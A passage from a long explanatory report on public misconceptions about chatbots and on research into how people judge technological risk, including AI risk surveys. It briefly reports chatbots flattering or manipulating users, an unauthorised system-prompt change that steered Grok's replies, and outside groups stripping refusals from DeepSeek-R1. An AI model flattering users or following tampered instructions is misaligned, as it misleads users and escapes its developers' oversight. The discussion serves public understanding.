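Lin describes a common view of chatbots as neutral models under a thin layer of politeness and refusals. It is unclear how common this view is. The surveys by Pew and Searchlight did not ask about it, and it is the only one of the six misconceptions that Lin did not find in the publishers' policies.

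The belief that a chatbot has an "unfiltered" version has some basis, because many products have separate filters that a developer can remove without retraining the model. Someone who confuses these filters with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, might demand that every chatbot have a switch for its "unfiltered" version. A developer could switch off the filters fairly easily, but going back to the model before fine-tuning would leave a system that continues text and might respond to a question with more questions. That system would also reflect the norms and omissions of its pretraining text, so it would not be neutral.

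Fine-tuning a model to refuse one subject can also change which other subjects it covers, how it writes and what else it refuses. For example, DeepSeek-R1 may stop its step-by-step reasoning when a longer question includes a politically sensitive part. People who believe that fine-tuning only adds a layer may see no need for further testing, but a rule that developers retest a model after fine-tuning would help to catch such side effects.

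Still, "removable" is closer to the truth than "neutral", as outside groups showed when they retrained or edited DeepSeek-R1 to answer political questions. Someone who knows only that fine-tuning changes a model deeply might wrongly think that a model trained to refuse questions about weapons will keep refusing after its developer publishes the weights.

Users of an ordinary app can't edit the model's weights. If the developer keeps the weights private, outsiders also can't easily tell whether a particular refusal comes from fine-tuning or from a separate filter, so someone who complains that "the filter" blocked her question may be right.

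## Do people think developers write a chatbot's answers by hand?

In the Searchlight survey, 21% of respondents said that an AI system follows a script of prewritten responses. The belief is understandable, since people write ordinary software line by line and telephone menus play recorded sentences. Others may hold a weaker version, in which nobody typed the reply but somebody at the company decided what it would say. The survey question did not cover that version, so the evidence for it comes mostly from interviews.

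### How people explain answers they dislike

 

*"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), an interview study of chatbot users, found that they held several theories of how ChatGPT produces its replies. Eight participants thought of ChatGPT as a "super searcher", and they often expected handwritten rules or human intervention to play a part. Six others understood that a single trained model generates the whole reply.

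Using focus groups, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) found in *Into the black box* that people form theories of how chatbots work by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", using chatbots and comparing them with familiar objects. Using a chatbot should weaken the belief that its answers are scripted, because the same question can get different answers. Some of the 20 Copilot users interviewed for *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) came to see its replies as partly a matter of luck. But experience doesn't always have this effect. One misconception listed in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* is that identical prompts always produce identical responses.

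Many people explain a chatbot's odd answers without supposing that a person wrote them. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp and colleagues in which novices thought the model was acting on its own when it gave nonsensical answers, while experienced users treated those answers as errors. Interviewees in CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* reasoned about chatbots by analogy with human thinking, and often assumed that a chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to.

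People who think chatbot answers are written by hand are sometimes right about refusals, because some refusals are canned text that a person wrote. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of how models respond to questions about political figures, separates canned refusals and error messages from refusals that the model generates. A generated refusal may reflect deliberate fine-tuning, but the study also counted some replies as refusals because the model said it did not know the politician. A user who sees only the reply may struggle to tell whether the model was censored or lacked the information.

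Refusals can also influence what people think the rule should be. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), flat refusals drew the worst reactions. How the chatbot responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in participants' ethical judgements, while the user's intent accounted for less than 0.1%. These results concern what participants thought a chatbot ought to do, not whether they thought the developer had planned the refusal.

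People suspect developers more strongly when a chatbot's answers seem politically slanted. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites research in which people perceived a leftward slant in answers about American politics. According to *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), people often interpret such a slant as evidence that developers have built in their own preferences. All six models in that study leaned left on three political tests, but their answers shifted greatly when the prompt identified the questioner as a conservative Republican, which would not happen with a fixed script. Developers' choices could still have caused both the slant and the tendency to adapt to the questioner, intentionally or not.

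In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) asked more directly about responsibility. They showed 34 mostly young participants pairs of replies, one manipulative, in 11 scenarios. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 participants blamed the company, eight blamed the model and two blamed the user. One accused the company of "intentionally" making the model behave this way. When a chatbot gave a list of dubious academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Others suspected a technical fault or didn't know whom to blame. The researchers had chosen the scenarios to illustrate manipulation, which may have encouraged participants to look for a motive.

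### Who gets the blame

People can blame a developer for a chatbot's answer without thinking the developer wrote it. Participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company when discussing who was responsible for an error.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave 50 people a story in which a user asks an AI system to make money and the system hacks bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and the user's at 45. A later experiment added a developer who had skipped the security tests. Participants in that experiment rated the developer and the AI similarly as causes of the loss, and rated the user lower than people had in the version without a developer.

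In another version, the user ordered the hacking and the developer had ignored a test that revealed the danger. Participants thought the developer was best placed to foresee the harm. This is a judgement about carelessness, and people can make it without believing that the developer wrote the chatbot's answers by hand. The developer had behaved badly in both versions, so the experiment doesn't show how people would judge a developer that had tested its system properly.

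In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in accidents involving AI. About 36% put some of the fault on the AI itself. One participant gave it 65% of the fault for deleting a business's data and did not separately blame the company that deployed it, saying the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another reasoned that the AI could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

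The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and asked everyone to divide the blame again. Three participants had started with the same division in a case about a leaked manuscript:

| Division of fault | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
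| Another afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Only one of the three participants transferred the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. Another raised everyone's share roughly in proportion, and the third blamed the company less than before. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had originally blamed the AI, participants moved some of its share to the victim or the user. The number falls to 26 of 95 if we count only changes that went beyond raising everyone's share in proportion. People who stop blaming the AI therefore don't always blame the company instead.

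### What developers control

Developers write guidelines for good answers and control the training, system prompt, filters and sampling, but most of these choices only make some kinds of answer more likely. They choose the exact words only when they replace the model's output with a prepared message.

Suppose a developer instructs a chatbot to tell users to check the label whenever it states a dose of medicine. If the chatbot follows the instruction 999 times in 1,000, and people ask it a million questions about doses a day, about 1,000 answers a day will break the rule. The developer can't predict which ones. A tester who tries 1,000 typical questions has about a 37% chance of seeing no failure at all. These figures are invented, but they show how a developer can control the general pattern of a chatbot's answers and still be surprised by a particular reply.

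### The instruction that changed Grok

In May 2025 a baseball podcast asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, about Gunnar Henderson's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that Grok answered the question and then produced a monologue about attacks on white farmers in South Africa. For a few hours, it kept returning to the subject in replies to users of X, Musk's social media platform.

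xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's prompt at about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to the company, which called it unauthorised. Arab News' *Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial politics was ‘unauthorized’* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an employee. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company says that the change bypassed its normal review and promises additional checks. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts so that the public could comment on changes, as IT-Online reports.

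If xAI's account is true, anyone who suspected that a person had caused these replies was right. One instruction had changed what Grok said in conversations unrelated to South Africa. But it is very unlikely that anyone wrote the reply that began with Gunnar Henderson's statistics and moved on to farmers. The model would have composed it from the podcast's question and the new instruction.

It was harder to tell whether the replies reflected company policy. xAI had an interest in blaming a rogue employee, and SpaceDaily notes that Musk had accused South African leaders of pushing for genocide. Grok told one user that its "creators at xAI" had instructed it to discuss the subject. This fits xAI's account of a changed prompt, but a chatbot generates its explanations the same way as its other text, so they are weak evidence of who approved the change.

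Grok also questioned the historical consensus on how many people were killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not said whether the same prompt change was responsible. Similar replies can have different causes, and outsiders may need the developer's records to identify those causes.

### What a belief in scripts could do to public input

There is no direct evidence that this belief changes which rules people want. The interviews covered how people explain a chatbot's answers, and the experiments measured whom they blame, but neither tested whether people who think the answers are scripted prefer different rules. Nguyen and colleagues studied a related belief and found that people who credited everyday AI systems with more planning and self-control were only slightly more likely to blame the AI (a correlation of 0.12). Believing that answers are scripted could have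 a similarly small effect. The following examples are therefore inferences about what this belief might lead people to ask for.

Someone who receives an offensive answer may ask the company to delete the sentence. Unless the sentence is a canned message, the chatbot generated it, so there is no stored answer or database entry to delete or correct. A description of the unwanted behaviour, with several examples, could be more useful to the developer.

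A person who thinks developers write a chatbot's answers by hand may also expect it to obey a rule every time, as a ticket machine does. If she learned that some failures were unavoidable, she might accept a rule that sets a maximum failure rate and requires the company to report serious cases. If she considers each failure serious enough, she might instead decide that even one failure in 1,000 is too many and ask the company to withdraw the feature.

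Someone who thinks an employee approved each answer will see a chatbot's errors as company policy. A consultation might receive a screenshot of a chatbot insulting one political party, along with a demand that the company stop its campaign against that party. A single screenshot can't establish that a campaign exists. Asking the question many times, and swapping the parties, would give better evidence of a consistent slant, but finding out whether anyone intended it would require internal documents.

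The belief could also lead people to overlook behaviour that nobody chose. Only about half of Shi and colleagues' participants recognised excessive flattery as manipulative. The researchers argue that training a model on people's preferences can reward empty agreement, so a chatbot may praise someone for stopping her medication even though no employee wanted it to. A requirement to test for flattery would cover such behaviour whatever its cause, unlike a rule against instructing chatbots to flatter users.

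### Does the belief put responsibility in the right place?

Someone who thinks the company wrote an answer will naturally hold the company responsible for it. There are good reasons to do so, because the company decided to release the chatbot, earns money from it and can change it. The tribunal in the Air Canada case held the airline liable without finding that anyone there had written the false information.

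Nguyen and colleagues describe legal arguments that lead to the same result. An employer can be liable for an employee's careless act that it did not order, and a manufacturer for a defective product even if it was not negligent. They report that the European Union applies this stricter form of product liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026.

The mistaken belief that a chatbot's answers are scripted might protect people from a worse mistake, which is to excuse the company. The juror who put 65% of the fault on the AI excused the company because it had not taken part in the deletion. Someone who thought the company had programmed every action would have been less likely to excuse it.

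But the belief can also make a company seem guiltier than it is, because writing a harmful answer is worse than failing to prevent one. When the user in Carro and Lagnado's story ordered the AI to hack bank accounts, participants rated his blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. Someone who assumed that the developer had scripted the theft might blame that user too little. A woman who wants a company to pay for its chatbot's bad medical advice can still want that after learning that nobody wrote the advice, though she would have less reason to accuse the company of lying.

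## How do people judge which technologies are dangerous?

People who know that nobody writes a chatbot's answers by hand still have to judge how dangerous the chatbot is. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge the dangers of technologies such as cars, pesticides and nuclear power. Much of this research is about why the public fears nuclear power more than most experts do.

### Starr's accident statistics

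Research on how people judge risk grew partly out of disagreement with a 1969 article in *Science* by Chauncey Starr, a dean of engineering in California. Starr used the risks people already took, rather than a survey, to try to estimate how much risk they would accept. He assumed that society had found, by trial and error, a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities. For example, he counted four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt conventional power station and used that figure as a standard for nuclear power.

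Starr concluded that the risk people accept rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so they would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He also estimated that they accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones with the same benefit. He counted only deaths, which he regarded as a first step towards a fuller analysis.

Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed preferences". Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, contrast this approach with psychometric surveys, which ask people directly. An advantage of Starr's approach is that people may not behave the way their survey answers suggest. But someone who drives to work every day may not know the risk, or may have no bus to take instead, so her driving is poor evidence that she finds the risk acceptable.

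### Thirty activities and nine characteristics

Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, and their husbands to judge the risks of 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Their study, *How safe is safe enough?*, established the psychometric paradigm, in which researchers ask people to rate many hazards on many characteristics and then analyse the patterns in their ratings.

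Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online, using wording close to the original. One group ranked the activities by their risk of causing death, and the other by their benefit to society. Both groups gave their lowest-ranked activity a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an activity that seemed twice as risky got 20.

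Everyone then judged whether the present risk of each activity was acceptable. If it wasn't, they said how many times safer the activity would have to be. They could also say that it could be riskier, and by how much. Finally, they rated every activity from 1 to 7 on nine characteristics. The averages for three of the activities show how differently people can see two sources of radiation:

| Characteristic (meaning of a high score) | Nuclear power | X-rays | Motor vehicles |
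|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 5.1 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Delayed in effect | 4.4 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| Unknown to the people exposed | 3.6 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Unknown to science | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Controllable by skill or care | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Old and familiar | 3.7 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Kills many people at once | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Dreaded | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Fatal when something goes wrong | 5.7 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
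| **Perceived risk** (10 = least risky activity) | 64 | 20 | 50 |

Participants thought science understood the risks of nuclear power and X-rays about equally well. Their views of the two differed most on how many people each might kill at once.

The answers also cast doubt on Starr's assumption that people accept existing risks. The instructions defined a risk as acceptable if the benefits of further safety would not outweigh the drawbacks. By that definition, half of the judgements in the 1978 study, and about a quarter in the repeat, were that an activity should be safer. Neither study found a significant relationship between an activity's perceived risk and its perceived benefit.

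### From ratings to a map

The researchers average the ratings to get nine numbers for each activity, then calculate how closely each pair of characteristics is correlated across the 30 activities. A correlation of 1 means two characteristics rise together perfectly, and −1 means one falls perfectly as the other rises. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, the correlation was −0.80 between involuntary and controllable, and 0.75 between dreaded and fatal.

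Since many of the characteristics overlap, a statistical method called factor analysis can replace the nine numbers with a few scores that preserve most of the pattern. With two factors, and with every characteristic converted to a common scale, the calculation assumes that

rating of hazard h on characteristic j ≈ a(j) × D(h) + b(j) × U(h)

where D(h) and U(h) are the hazard's scores on the two factors, and a(j) and b(j) measure how strongly the characteristic is related to each factor. The researchers choose the numbers that best reproduce the correlations. They then name each factor after the characteristics most strongly related to it, which takes some judgement.

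Fischhoff and colleagues named their factors dread risk and unknown risk. In later studies, dread risk includes lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and unequal burdens. Unknown risk includes novelty, unobservability, delayed effects and poor understanding of the hazard. The groupings can differ slightly between studies. In the 1978 study, involuntariness was grouped mainly with unknown risk, but in the repeat study it contributed more to dread risk.

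The psychologist Paul Slovic, one of the 1978 researchers, presented a larger version in his review *Perception of risk* (1987). It used 18 characteristics to place 81 hazards on a map. Dread increases from left to right and unknown risk from bottom to top. Nuclear reactor accidents are near the top right because people dread them and consider them poorly understood, while bicycles are near the bottom left.

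Slovic found that dread mattered more than unknown risk. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce it. If this holds for AI, knowing how much people dread a particular use of it would help predict which rules they will ask for.

The link between perceived risk and the wish to reduce it may be less reliable than Slovic's review suggests. In the 1978 study, the correlation was 0.75 in one group and 0.66 in the other. Fox-Glassman and Weber found correlations of only 0.25 and 0.19, neither statistically significant. Their participants gave handguns the highest risk score, 77, yet on average considered the current level of risk roughly acceptable.

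Some of their other answers are hard to believe. Participants who had rated risks wanted skiing to be about 12 times safer but motor vehicles only about eight times safer, even though they considered driving much riskier. Some participants may have misunderstood the question or entered extreme numbers, which could have hidden a real relationship. The 1978 participants came from a group that the researchers considered liberal and environmentally minded, so they may have been unusually willing to restrict whatever they feared. Neither result makes it safe to assume that people who call a technology very risky also want the government to restrict it.

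### What people mean by risk

Slovic's review also compares how three groups of laypeople and a panel of experts ranked the 30 activities by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students both ranked nuclear power first, while members of a business and civic club ranked it 8th and the experts ranked it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays 7th, but the three lay groups ranked them 22nd, 17th and 24th, respectively.

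The experts' rankings closely followed estimates of yearly deaths. Laypeople could also estimate yearly deaths fairly well when researchers asked for them, but when asked about "risk", they also considered such things as catastrophic potential and the threat to future generations. Slovic therefore rejects the explanation that laypeople didn't know how many people each activity kills.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes experiments in which researchers told students and members of the League of Women Voters that about 50,000 Americans died in motor accidents each year, then asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. Participants usually knew which causes killed the most people and which killed the fewest, but they overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. They also thought that accidents killed as many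 people as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many.

Participants were therefore better at ranking causes of death than at estimating the number of deaths, and their estimates depended heavily on how the researchers asked. A second group, told that electrocution killed 1,000 people a year instead of the figure for motor accidents, gave lower estimates for most causes, in some cases by a factor of five. In another experiment, people who estimated the death rate from influenza directly gave an average of 393 deaths per 100,000 cases. Others learned that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and estimated how many die. Their average was 4,800 deaths, or only 6 per 100,000 cases.

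A result from Fox-Glassman and Weber complicates Slovic's explanation. They followed the 1978 instructions, which told participants to consider the risk of dying, but participants still gave nuclear power a higher score than motor vehicles. The participants may have considered other concerns despite the instructions, or they may have believed that nuclear power would eventually kill more people.

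Slovic and colleagues report that opponents of nuclear power thought a serious accident was likely within their lifetimes and might kill hundreds of thousands or even millions of people. Someone who expected one accident every 50 years, with three million deaths each time, would expect an average of 60,000 deaths a year, more than American roads then caused. She could rank nuclear power as more dangerous than cars by counting deaths alone.

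Her ranking would then depend on a factual premise about accidents. Someone else might expect far fewer deaths but consider 1,000 deaths in one disaster worse than 1,000 separate deaths, a value judgement that philosophers and risk analysts dispute. In the earlier inequality, the first person has a high p, the believed chance of harm, and the second has a high H, the weight given to that harm. Both might give nuclear power a risk score of 64.

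### Averages and individuals

The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that the psychometric paradigm seemed more successful than it was because its researchers analysed average ratings. Two factors might explain most of the differences between hazards' average ratings but only a small part of the differences between individuals' judgements.

For example, suppose people give three hazards average dread ratings of 2, 4 and 6, and average risk scores of 20, 40 and 60. These averages fall on a straight line. But the middle hazard's averages could come from one person who gave it 2 for dread and 60 for risk, and another who gave it 6 for dread and 20 for risk. For that hazard, the person who felt more dread saw less risk.

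Fox-Glassman and Weber's results suggest that Sjöberg was right to worry about averages. Agreement among the 33 people who rated risks was only 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. This means the average correlation between two people's rankings was about 0.35, so one person's ranking would account for about an eighth of the variation in another's.

If people agreed no better than this, the average rankings of two groups of 33 should still have a correlation of about 0.95, because averaging cancels out most individual differences. This helps explain how the average risk scores in the repeat study could keep much the same order as in 1978, with a correlation of 0.83, even though participants disagreed with one another.

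Averages are good enough to show which technologies worry the public most, but they are much less useful for working out why a particular person wants a rule. If a consultation found that people on average dreaded AI companions and wanted them restricted, its organisers would still have to compare individual answers to learn whether the people who dreaded AI companions were the same people who wanted them restricted.

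### Do the characteristics cause the fear?

A hazard's position on the map also can't show why people fear it. Margolis (1997), in *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition*, accepts that perceived risk correlates with characteristics such as being involuntary or unfamiliar, but doubts that these characteristics cause the perception. People may describe a technology as unfamiliar and uncontrollable because they already think it is dangerous.

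Margolis gives the example of nuclear waste, which still seemed unfamiliar to people after tens of thousands of shipments without a notable accident. In 1986 a truck carrying low-level waste got stuck under a low overpass in New York. Nobody was hurt and nothing leaked, but the accident still led to an investigation and considerable local news coverage. Margolis thinks the accident got this coverage because people were already afraid of nuclear waste, and that the coverage then made them more afraid.

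By contrast, people tend to regard the risks of driving as voluntary, even though most people have to travel by car and can do little about drunk drivers or badly designed roads. Margolis suspects that people call a risk voluntary partly because it doesn't worry them.

Margolis makes a similar argument about trust, concluding that people distrust officials partly because they can't believe the message. If people refuse to believe a government agency's assurances about nuclear waste, then almost by definition they don't trust the agency on that subject. Polls at the time showed that Americans still trusted scientists and doctors, yet reassuring reports from panels of scientists and doctors had little effect on the most disputed risks. By contrast, *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) lists trust in the people who manage a technology among the reasons the public accepts its risks. Both could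 be right, since distrust and disbelief can reinforce each other.

Margolis also criticises the number of explanations. One well-known list has 19 factors that raise or lower concern but omits the expected amount of harm. He finds this absurd, because nobody thinks that likely damage is irrelevant. With so many factors, a researcher can explain almost any fear after the fact. For example, identifiable victims are supposed to increase concern, but when the victims aren't identifiable, the researcher can point to uncertainty or delayed effects instead.

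This is a good reason to distrust explanations made after the event, but not predictions made beforehand. The repeat study offers a little evidence that participants' answers about risk did not shape their other ratings, because those who had rated only benefits described the activities in much the same way as those who had rated risks. However, both groups could have been afraid of nuclear power before the study began. A better test would be to describe the same unfamiliar technology to two groups, changing only whether people can choose to avoid it, and compare how risky each group thinks it is.

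Margolis's own explanation is that people often notice either the danger of a technology or the benefits they would lose by restricting it, but not both. When they see only the danger, almost any precaution seems worthwhile. For example, someone who pictured a chatbot recommending a fatal dose might want it to refuse all questions about medicines, without thinking of the people who would lose useful answers. She would leave the benefit, B, out of the inequality, and reassuring her that the risk is voluntary would not correct the omission.

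### Are experts better judges?

Even if experts and laypeople rank hazards differently, expertise may not be the reason. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine empirical studies comparing the two groups. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had methodological weaknesses, and the later ones did not separate expertise from social and demographic differences known to correlate with risk judgements. For example, if a study compared well-paid middle-aged engineers with students, age and income might explain part of the difference in their judgements.

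The nine studies were too weak to establish the difference many people took for granted, but they didn't prove the groups equally good either. Slovic's comparison has some of the same problems, since it relied on a small, mixed panel of experts.

*An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) reports a later, better test of accuracy. Only one earlier study had checked experts' and laypeople's estimates against actual death rates, and it had just 15 experts from various fields. The new study compared a larger group of experts, underwriters who assess risks for insurance companies, with university students. The researchers asked for frequencies of death and avoided the word "risk", which people might interpret in different ways.

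The underwriters did better on several measures, but only by small margins. Both groups overestimated how likely people were to die from the conditions, and underestimated how much that likelihood varied between conditions. Both ranked the conditions quite well, as participants in the earlier experiments had. These results suggest that the underwriters' experience gave them only a limited advantage, even on a task close to their work. They don't show how either group would do on a subject where the students lacked basic knowledge, such as how a reactor's safety systems work.

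Radiation experts seem to disagree with the public about particular hazards. According to Slovic, most of them consider nuclear power less risky than the public does, but consider medical X-rays and radon, a naturally occurring radioactive gas, more risky. He still concludes that differences in knowledge don't explain the disagreement in any simple way.

### A technology without death statistics

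Researchers can use the psychometric method on a technology that has not yet killed anyone, because people can rate how new or uncontrollable it seems without accident records. Some researchers have used the method on AI. The average ratings can show which uses people find most alarming and which characteristics they associate with those uses. A high rating for unknown risk might be accurate, because scientists may not yet understand the risks of a new technology.

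The results depend on what the researchers ask people to rate. If they had asked only about "radiation", a single score would have hidden the large difference between how people rate X-rays and nuclear power. Similarly, a single score for "AI" would combine chatbots that answer medical questions with systems that control weapons.

Opinions of a new technology may also change as it becomes familiar. On average, participants in the repeat of the 1978 study rated the 30 activities as older, more controllable and better understood than the original participants had. Nuclear power still ranked near the top for perceived risk, so people can become more familiar with a technology and continue to fear it.

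The method can't show whether people are too afraid. Researchers could compare estimates of motor vehicle deaths with official statistics, but Slovic and colleagues point out that serious reactor accidents were too rare for such a comparison. Experts instead estimated the chances of an accident with mathematical models and fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system could fail. They had to use judgement to decide what to include, and any failure they didn't think of would make the system look safer than it was.

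People can easily overlook what a fault tree leaves out. In one experiment, researchers showed people a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be the cause. Those who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". A second group saw the tree without three of its branches, including ignition and starter faults. Those causes now belonged under "other", so this group should have put 46.8% there, but it put only about twice as much as the first group. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did almost as badly.

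Slovic and colleagues conclude that vivid images can make laypeople too fearful, while experts can fail to imagine how a system might go wrong. The gap between the two groups' ratings of nuclear power therefore did not show which group was closer to the truth, and the same would be true of a gap in ratings of a new use of AI. If a survey also asked people how many serious injuries or deaths they expected in a year, researchers could at least check those estimates once reliable figures existed.

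## Do the public and experts disagree about which AI behaviours are dangerous?

Researchers have begun asking experts and the public the same questions about AI, as Slovic did about nuclear power and X-rays. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also from Germany.

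Each participant rated 15 of 71 short scenarios about what AI might do or cause within ten years, such as "promotes innovation" or "destroys humanity". They judged how likely each scenario was, how much risk it posed to them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The researchers converted answers from six-point scales to scores from −100 to +100, so one step on the original scale equals 40 points.

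### Similar rankings, different levels

The public gave the scenarios an average risk score of 35, and experts gave them 19, a gap of less than half a step on the scale. Experts also thought the scenarios more likely (25 against 13) and more useful (15 against −5) than the public did. Both groups rated the scenarios negatively overall, with an average of −4 among experts and −20 among the public.

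The public and experts largely agreed on which scenarios were riskiest. Both ranked misuse by criminals first and AI determining warfare third. From the published averages, we calculate a correlation of about 0.8 between the two groups' risk scores across the 71 scenarios. The disagreements below are exceptions to this general agreement.

| In ten years, AI… | Risk score, experts | Risk score, public |
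|---|---|---|
| helps us to have better relationships | −31 | 33 |
| explains its decisions | −51 | 11 |
| creates many jobs | −21 | 29 |
| flies aeroplanes on its own | −13 | 37 |
| drives cars on its own | −11 | 36 |
| decides on medical treatments | 13 | 46 |
| destroys many jobs | 46 | 49 |
| makes independent decisions that affect our lives | 50 | 53 |
| is misused by criminals | 78 | 68 |
| supervises our behaviour in public | 62 | 46 |
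| independently writes news | 70 | 50 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 62 | 38 |

The top three rows are odd, because AI creating many jobs does not seem risky. The public thought this scenario unlikely, so some people may have been expressing disbelief or a general dislike of AI. The gaps over aeroplanes, cars and medical treatments are easier to interpret as disagreements about danger.

Experts saw more risk than the public did in 17 of the 71 scenarios. Many of these concern bias, surveillance or control over information. Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so a gap of less than 20 to 25 points on a single scenario could be due to chance. But experts gave higher risk scores to AI that knows everything about a person, AI that controls what messages people receive and AI that comes under the influence of an elite. Chance is less likely to explain this many similar gaps.

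Some of the public's answers look hasty. On average, the public gave both AI destroying humanity and AI administering justice an overall score of −43, while experts gave them −81 and −12 respectively. Ordinary Germans probably don't consider an AI judge as bad as human extinction. The typical participant finished the survey in about ten minutes, which left less than eight seconds for each rating. Brauner and colleagues accept that they measured quick emotional reactions more than considered judgements.

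### Do experts give risk less weight?

Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts give less weight to AI's risks than the public does. When two members of the public agreed about AI's benefits but one rated its risks 10 points higher, that person's overall score for AI was typically 3.6 points lower. Among experts, the same difference in perceived risk lowered the overall score by only 2 points. Perceived benefits had about twice as much influence as perceived risks on the public's overall scores, and about three times as much on the experts'.

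An appendix to the study compares scenarios instead of people, and there the difference in the weight of risk almost disappears. With every score on the scale from −100 to +100, the results are

experts: overall score ≈ −7.0 − 0.48 × risk + 0.80 × benefit

public: overall score ≈ 1.4 − 0.50 × risk + 0.71 × benefit

This comparison is more useful for behaviour rules, since a rule concerns a particular thing that AI does. The public gave aeroplanes that fly themselves 37 for risk, 14 for benefit and −7 overall, while the experts gave them 44 overall. Putting the public's risk and benefit scores into the experts' formula gives an overall score of about −14. So the experts would probably have rated these aeroplanes negatively too if they had seen the same risk and benefit as the public did.

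The disagreement over aeroplanes therefore seems to come from how risky and how useful each group thinks they are. Values might still play a part, because a "risk" score can reflect both how likely people think harm is and how much that harm matters to them, and the survey did not separate the two.

### Agreement about errors, disagreement about jobs

American surveys show a larger gap in general attitudes. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares Pew surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts, conducted between August and October 2024. The researchers found the experts among the authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

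Much of this gap disappeared when the questions were about particular faults. Among the public, 66% were highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI, compared with 70% of the experts, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. The groups differed much more over AI's possible effects on society. Among the public, 56% were highly concerned about job loss and 57% about less connection between people, compared with 25% and 37% of the experts.

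The public was sometimes less pessimistic than the experts. Only 33% of the public thought there would be fewer jobs for truck drivers in 20 years, compared with 62% of the experts.

Most of the experts sampled were men, and 63% of the men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. Rowe and Wright's objection about social differences therefore applies here too. But if half of the experts had been women, the overall figure would still have been about 50%, far above the public's 17%, so sex explains only a small part of the gap. This adjustment doesn't account for income or career, and someone who has built a career on AI has reasons to think well of it.

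Despite their different expectations, about six in ten of the public and 56% of the experts worried more that government regulation of AI would be too weak than that it would go too far. The two groups could share this concern for different reasons.

### A specialists' list and a public poll

People who study AI's risks for a living are a different group from people who present papers at AI conferences. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 specialists in AI risk using a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds, panellists see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and can revise their own.

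The panel considered 24 risks over the five years to 2030. For each risk, panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, financial losses of over $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy. In the scenario where companies and governments took no new precautions, three risks tied for the highest average severity: AI with dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. False information and the concentration of power followed closely.

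A year later, pollsters asked Americans about the dangers of AI's growth. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the results of this ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, published in October 2026. It is tempting to put the two lists side by side:

| Danger in the poll | Americans who see a "high risk" | Nearest category in the Delphi study | Panel's judgement |
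|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% | Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% chance of catastrophe |
| The loss of many jobs | 65% | Inequality and unemployment | 11% chance, even with practical safeguards |
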